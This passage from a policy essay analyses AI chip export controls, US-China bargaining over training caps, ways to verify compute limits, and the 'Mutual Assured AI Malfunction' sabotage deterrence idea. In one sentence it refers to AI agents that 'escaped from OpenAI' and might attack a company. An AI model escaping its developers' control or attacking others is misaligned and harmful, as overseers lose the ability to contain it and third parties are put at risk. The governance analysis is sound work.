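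The Dutch still cannot easily refuse, because ASML cannot quickly replace its American parts and its largest customers also depend on American technology. But a law passed over Dutch objections would give ASML a reason to start designing those parts out, as European satellite makers once did, and would make the defection that Farrell and Newman warned about slightly more likely.

### Hosts in Southeast Asia and Brazil

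*US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars of investment in Southeast Asia, where they want land, electricity and new customers. The Megaspeed case and the trade statistics from Malaysia and Indonesia help explain why BIS included those two countries, Singapore and Thailand in its November licence requirement, along with Brazil. Brazil also has Chinese customers for its data centres. ByteDance's TikTok announced a large project in the state of Ceará in 2025.

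Singapore responded cautiously, calling itself "a trusted international business hub" and saying that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. It was also discussing the details of the rule with American officials (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore's prosecutors had already charged three men with fraud under its own laws in February 2025, for allegedly lying to server suppliers about where the equipment would end up.

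In July 2025, ten days after reports that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began to require a permit and 30 days' notice for exporting American AI chips. The threat changed Malaysian law quickly, but it is less clear that it changed the trade. According to figures collected by Nanos and colleagues, expensive servers were still moving from Malaysia to China in 2026.

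The November rule adds pressure on governments that tolerate evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may restrict imports from such a country, require more licences or downgrade the country's status under US export rules. It may also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions could hurt people who have nothing to do with AI, such as workers in Malaysia's large electronics industry. That gives the Malaysian government a strong reason to act against evasion, but the penalty is also harder for Washington to use because American companies buy those electronics.

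The exemption for American-owned buyers already puts local data-centre companies at a disadvantage. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) worry about the region's reputation and its AI ambitions, though they also see an opportunity to tighten oversight.

Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* adds that the region's governments have to decide whose technology to build on. They have little choice for now, because Huawei is keeping its AI chips for customers in China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. If Huawei starts exporting in volume, slow or unpredictable American licensing will give these governments a good reason to buy from it.

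### The Gulf's better terms

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, but they have bargained for them far more successfully. When Trump visited in May 2025, his administration reached a preliminary deal that would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If these were all Blackwell chips, one year's supply would equal more than half of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Actual approvals have been smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Each approval covered about as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger campus.

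The UAE had made several concessions in return. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Emirati government promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and American companies were to receive about four-fifths of the chips under the 2025 deal. Southeast Asian governments cannot match that money and have less control over what happens to the chips. Abu Dhabi's rulers can tell G42 to drop a supplier, while Malaysia has to police many private traders and data-centre operators.

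### When cutting off supply changes behaviour

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as a state exploiting its position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage". For there to be a bargain, the other side must be able to do something to keep or regain its supply.

Suppose a cut-off would cost a country H a year for the T years it needs to find a replacement, and giving in would cost it K once. If giving in ends the threat for good, the country should give in when K is less than H × T. If the other side might cut it off anyway, with probability r, giving in saves only (1 − r) × H × T on average, before subtracting K. With invented values of H = 10, T = 5 and K = 20, the country should give in if r is below 60%.

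In 2025 the United States faced a high H and a long T for rare earths, and Beijing asked for concessions that Washington could make quickly. Washington made them and also paid for new mines, since a concession can give a country time to reduce T. For similar reasons, the Emirati government gave up little by dropping Huawei. The Netherlands accepted a small K in 2023, but the MATCH Act would make K much larger. Malaysia could pass a permit rule easily, but enforcing it properly would be harder.

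China's position on the most advanced chips is different, because Washington has named no concession that would get Beijing these chips. In the formula, r is close to 1, so concessions gain China almost nothing and its best response is to shorten T by replacing American technology. The controls can still serve their main purpose of delaying China, but they cannot make Beijing restrain its own AI developers unless Washington offers to loosen the controls in return. When Trump loosened them for the H200, he asked for a quarter of the revenue but did not ask for any limit on Chinese AI.

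## What an agreement between rivals would need

Suppose Washington offered to license more chip exports to China if both countries banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's threshold. Both governments could prefer that deal to an open race and still fail to make it. One might object that the other gains more, or expect the other to break the deal as soon as it benefited from doing so. Or they might find no way to check compliance without exposing their own secrets. Political scientists treat these as separate obstacles, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

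### Who gains more

The cap would stop American developers first. At the H100 speeds used earlier, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 25 days, while Huawei's Horinger campus would need almost a year. Chinese developers could keep catching up until they reached the cap too.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argues that states judge a deal by relative gains as well as by what they get themselves. He writes a state's satisfaction with a deal as

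U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it minds a gap between them. Grieco thinks that k is always above zero, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy, and that it rises with hostility. If the cap were worth 10 points to the United States and 30 to China, the American result would be 10 − 20k. Washington would reject a deal that benefits it once k exceeded 0.5.

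The same concern makes cheating more attractive. In the earlier example with a 10% risk of disaster, a state that raced alone scored 50 and left its rival with −30, while mutual restraint gave each 70. Under Grieco's formula, racing alone scores 50 + 80k, which exceeds 70 once k is above 0.25, so even moderate rivalry turns that stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Snidal (1991) replies in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose each state compares its gain with the average gain of the others. If there are only two states, a deal that gives A 10 and B 30 leaves A 20 behind. If there are six states and the other four gain nothing from the deal, A's five rivals gain 6 on average, so A comes out 4 ahead.

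Snidal accepts that relative gains matter most when there are only two states, which is close to the situation in AI. More states could even make a cap harder to agree on. A trade deal puts both partners ahead of outsiders, but a cap on training would let outsiders, such as developers in France or the Emirates, catch up with the two states that accepted it.

Negotiators can deal with unequal gains by changing the terms. The United States might keep a higher cap, or China might ease its controls on rare earths in exchange for an equal cap. But Salib warns that China will not agree to stay in second place, which is a reason to doubt that it would accept a higher American cap.

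### Promises that stop paying

Better terms do not help if one side expects the other to break them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) observes that war destroys things, so some peaceful division should always leave both sides better off than fighting. One reason he gives for why states may still fight is the commitment problem, in which they can see a better division but one of them could not be trusted to stick to it later.

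Fearon's main example is a shift in power. In a simplified version, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 a year for two years. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 and the winner gets everything from then on. A has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but B is growing stronger, and next year A's chance will be 30%.

- If A fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and B expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3.
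- If they keep the peace, B can offer A the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year B could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it will leave A no more than 0.4. A's total is at most 1.4.

A therefore fights, although both states would have done better with a split that gave A 1.6 and B 0.4 over the two years. That split would require B to promise A 0.6 next year, when B will be strong enough to take more. Both states have complete information in this example, so spies and inspectors would not help.

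If an American company were close to building a system that would give the United States a decisive advantage, Washington could offer China a deal. China would stop its own work and leave the project alone, and in return Washington would share the benefits and never use the system against Chinese interests. Beijing would have to ask what would hold a future president to that promise once the system existed.

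A deal between rivals can hold if neither side ever gains much by breaking it. Washington could release chips in instalments, for instance 50,000 for each quarter in which inspectors confirm that China is keeping to a cap on training. If China cheated, it would lose the next instalment, and if Washington stopped delivering, China would have given up only three months of training above the cap. Instalments would not work for a promise about a decisive advantage, because nobody can hand over such an advantage in parts.

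### Inspection that reveals too much

An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but inspection also shows a rival where a state is weak and what to attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal is possible only if a state can safely allow enough inspection to catch cheating. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of the trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arming between the world wars and in the Cold War. By their count, those three contests account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

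The earlier example shows how narrow the gap may be. With a 2% risk of disaster, mutual restraint gives each state 70 points, racing alone 90 and mutual racing 40. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability x, and the other side then races too, cheating is worth 90 − 50x, which falls below 70 once x passes 40%. Suppose total inspection would expose secrets worth 100 points, and partial inspection a proportionate share. A state would then accept inspection only up to x = 30%, where restraint is worth no more than mutual racing. No deal is possible, because deterring cheating requires more than 40%. If a better method halved what the inspectors learned, the limit would rise to 60%, and any level between 40% and 60% would work.

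An inspector at an AI data centre could tell whether a training run exceeds the cap by examining the code, the training logs and the weights. But a competitor could use the same information to repeat the run, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to break in.

| Obstacle | Would perfect inspection remove it? | Would a guarantee that both sides comply remove it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
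| Relative gains | No | No | Unequal limits, or compensation |
| Commitment problem | No | Yes | Small steps, a slower shift in power |
| Inspection and secrecy | Yes, if it revealed nothing else | Yes | Narrower measurements |

### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, lets us test Coe and Vaynman's argument against a deal that did happen. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

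A complete ban needed less inspection than a limit would have. With a limit of 500 missiles, inspectors would have had to count mobile launchers and so learn where to find them. Under the ban, the two sides disclosed only the locations of missiles they were about to destroy, and finding a single missile afterwards would prove a violation.

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk was the hard case because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors lived outside the gate and used an X-ray machine that imaged part of each large canister, enough to tell the two missiles apart without showing the whole design. Washington had earlier demanded inspections almost anywhere at short notice. When the Soviet side showed it might agree, American officials worried about their own secret sites and defence contractors, and asked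 for less.

The theory fits all this but does not explain the timing well. Talks had collapsed in 1983, and inspection technology changed little in the next four years, but a new Soviet leader was less afraid of exposure. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that could be described as a drop in the harm expected from exposure, but nobody could have measured that harm in advance. The treaty also stayed in force after its inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

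Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk had to tell banned missiles from similar permitted ones. Verifying a cap on AI training would resemble that task more than the rest of the treaty, because the same chips that can run a forbidden training job will mostly be doing permitted work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen without a good way to tell forbidden work from permitted work. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly because visits to laboratories might expose companies' trade secrets.

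### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

According to Stan, the two presidents discussed shared AI safety standards in Beijing in May 2026 but reached no agreement, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up.

Trump and Xi's Washington summit in September produced a little more. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is almost the same and gives November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry said only that China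 respects the American term.

Neither side has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear how serious an incident must be to justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. If agents like those that escaped from OpenAI in July attacked a Chinese company, Washington might or might not call Beijing. The United States and the Soviet Union were more exact in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. The September summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details.

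Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Under that version, a general could order an offensive and let software choose every target.

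The official Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks. It does not mention military decisions, and it attributes the remark to Xi rather than to both presidents. The headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

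None of this is binding. The September texts commit the two governments to talk and set up a channel, with no penalty if they don't. The November understanding goes beyond the one that Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is known only from one official's description. It does not address which models companies may train.

We would expect these results from the three obstacles. A telephone line gives neither country an advantage, neither gains much by breaking the promise to have one, and each reveals only what it chooses to say. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when they trusted each other very little. A limit on training would face all three obstacles. The presidents have not reached the subject of chips either, since disputes over them remained open in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech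 disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start writing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They had discussed the subject for 13 years. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

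Even a binding treaty on these weapons would be very hard to verify. A drone that waits for a human to approve each target may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting, and its owner can change that setting after the inspectors leave. Large training runs are easier to monitor because they need thousands of scarce chips for weeks or months. The Geneva talks also concern how armies use AI, so they will not limit what OpenAI or DeepSeek may build.

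### Checking a training limit through chips

To enforce a cap of 10²⁷ operations, inspectors would need to know where large collections of chips are and what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways. These include security features inside the chips, separate devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. Much of the technology either does not exist yet or has not faced a serious attempt to defeat it.

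Each country would declare its large data centres and list the serial numbers of the chips in them. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If a site with 100,000 declared chips had secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, a random check of 300 serial numbers would find at least one missing with 95% probability. Inspections could start soon, since they need little more than lists and access. But they would detect only chips missing from declared sites, not chips that were never listed.

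A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) examines this method. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. Someone who extracted the secret key from a chip could also have another machine reply in the chip's place.

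Judging by Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system, location checks are close to ready for the company's newer chips. They would catch many smuggled chips, but they can't show what a chip is computing. Huawei would have to build the same feature into its own chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's version.

An agreement could include energy monitoring, because 100,000 H100s and their servers use about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Outsiders can spot a site that size in satellite images, as Epoch AI did at Horinger, but they can only roughly estimate its computing power.

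Inspectors can also get hints about what the chips are doing from a site's power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at once and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power demand swings up and down. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, treats these swings as a danger to the electricity grid and describes ways to smooth them, such as batteries or extra calculations during the pauses. The same measures would hide the pattern from an inspector, so power readings are poor evidence of what a site is running, though they are good evidence that it is in use.

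**Checks on computation.** A data centre could claim that it was only answering users' questions. Inspectors could test this by rerunning a random sample of the answers on a machine they trust. Tiny differences between chips can change a model's output, so even honest answers may not match exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) addresses this by comparing each word the server produced with the word a trusted copy would have chosen using the same random numbers. With 300 fragments of output, this method could almost perfectly distinguish a full model from one secretly compressed to save money. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared answers accounted for all of the chips' time, because a hidden training run could use whatever was left.

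A device beside each chip could check the work and report only whether it was within the limit, so inspectors would not need to see the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a processor in a sealed case that detects tampering, with an open design so that both countries can look for hidden functions. Its role would be similar to that of the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. The processor is still a proposal, and a state with a good chip laboratory would have a strong reason to try to defeat the seal.

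| Method | What it would catch | What it would miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites and chip counts | Chips moved out of declared sites | Undeclared sites | Usable soon, if both sides allow visits |
| Location checks | Smuggled chips that still answer | What a chip computes; chips without the feature | Close, for newer Nvidia chips |
| Satellites and energy monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Small sites; the type of work | In use, with wide margins of error |
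| Repeating samples of work | False claims about what the chips ran | Time left out of the records | Works in experiments |
| Sealed monitoring devices | Training above the limit at declared sites | Chips without a device | Not yet built for this use |

The distinction between training a model and running it is becoming less useful to inspectors. When developers train a model by rewarding good answers, much of the work is having the model write answers, which looks like ordinary use. This requires less communication between chips than earlier stages of training, so developers can spread it over distant sites. In 2025 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights this way, on machines scattered around the world (*INTELLECT-2*). The model was much smaller than those of leading developers, but inspectors who counted only large sites would have missed it.

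Hidden computing power matters more the faster it could break the cap. If 5% of Huawei's 2026 production went unrecorded, it would equal about 44,000 H100s, which would need almost two years to reach the cap of 10²⁷ operations, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing in that time. The chips already smuggled into China are more worrying. On Epoch AI's middle estimate, a quarter of them would equal 165,000 H100s and could reach the cap in under six months. They would be fairly easy to find on one site, where they would use more than 200 megawatts, but they would look like ordinary industry if spread over 20 sites of about 12 megawatts each.

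### Do export controls help or hurt?

Export controls give Washington something to trade, because a country that controls most of the supply of computing power can offer rivals more of it in return for limits and inspections. The controls also create records much like those an inspectorate would want, since sellers have to check their customers and some data-centre operators send BIS monthly reports.

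Washington has hardly used this leverage so far, and it is shrinking. Beijing already refuses most H200s, and Washington's promise of American chips will give it much less bargaining power if Huawei's production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic forecast.

The controls also make the records they create less reliable. Up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents are now untraced. Without the controls, nobody would have needed to smuggle chips, and Nvidia would know which Chinese companies had bought most of these. An agreement would probably need an amnesty that let Chinese companies declare smuggled chips without punishment. In the longer run, the controls shift production from TSMC, whose sales American officials can trace, to Chinese factories, whose output they have to estimate.

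Building location checks into exported chips also creates distrust. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American proposals to require location tracking in exported chips and claims that the chips could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing thus sees a threat in the same location check that would reassure Washington. Devices whose design both sides had inspected might overcome that objection, but a feature that Congress imposed only on exports would strengthen it.

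On balance, the controls probably make an agreement more likely over the next few years, provided Washington is willing to loosen them in exchange for something other than money. If it treats them as permanent, they will give Beijing more reason to hide its chips and build its own, and an agreement in the 2030s will be harder to verify than one made today.

### Could threats of sabotage replace a treaty?

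*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that states may restrain one another without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a rival tried to build a superintelligence that could disarm it, any great power would spy on the project and then sabotage it. Each state knows this, so each has reason not to try. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think that the great powers are already in it.

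*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes increasingly harsh measures that a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state might begin with espionage and covert interference, such as having an insider corrupt a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. To keep this deterrence stable, the paper recommends that states make clear what they would respond to and build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. It also recommends strict controls on chips and model weights to keep them from terrorists.

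Treaties against racing usually rely on the threat that the other side will start racing too. That threat is weak if the cheat is months ahead by the time anyone notices. The proposal fills this gap because sabotage does not require the other side to catch up. It also directly addresses Fearon's commitment problem, since a state that can stop a shift in power does not have to trust promises about what will follow it. Katzke and Futerman concluded from the same possibility of an attack that racing is self-defeating, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the attack, or the fear of it, to keep the peace.

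Critics doubt that a rival would know when to act, as *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a training run for a superintelligence may look much like one for the next commercial model. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the dangerous step to be AI that takes over AI research. Amodei says this has already begun, gradually and at several companies, which would leave no obvious day to attack. A state might act too late, or destroy an ordinary data centre by mistake.

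Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for long. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and restart a damaged training run from the last copy. It can't easily replace a bombed data centre, but bombing one in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so a threat to do it is hard to believe.

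Nuclear deterrence is a misleading comparison for MAIM because the timing differs. A country with missile submarines can wait, because it can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a country has to strike before its rival finishes its AI project, and may lose the chance if it waits. In Jervis's terms, this gives the advantage to attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also question the analogy, and whether such threats would produce stability, in their 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*.

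Each state would also want to escape the threat by burying its data centres, spreading them out or defending them better. The superpowers had a similar problem with missile defences and solved it in 1972 with a treaty that limited those defences, which kept both countries vulnerable. MAIM might need a similar treaty, with inspectors to check that nobody was hiding a data centre, and it would then face the obstacles it was supposed to avoid.

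If governments took the threat of attack seriously, they would treat their own developers differently, because a private company could provoke an attack on its country by starting a training run that a rival misread. They would want advance notice of every very large run and the power to forbid it, which voluntary commitments like the White House accord do not provide.
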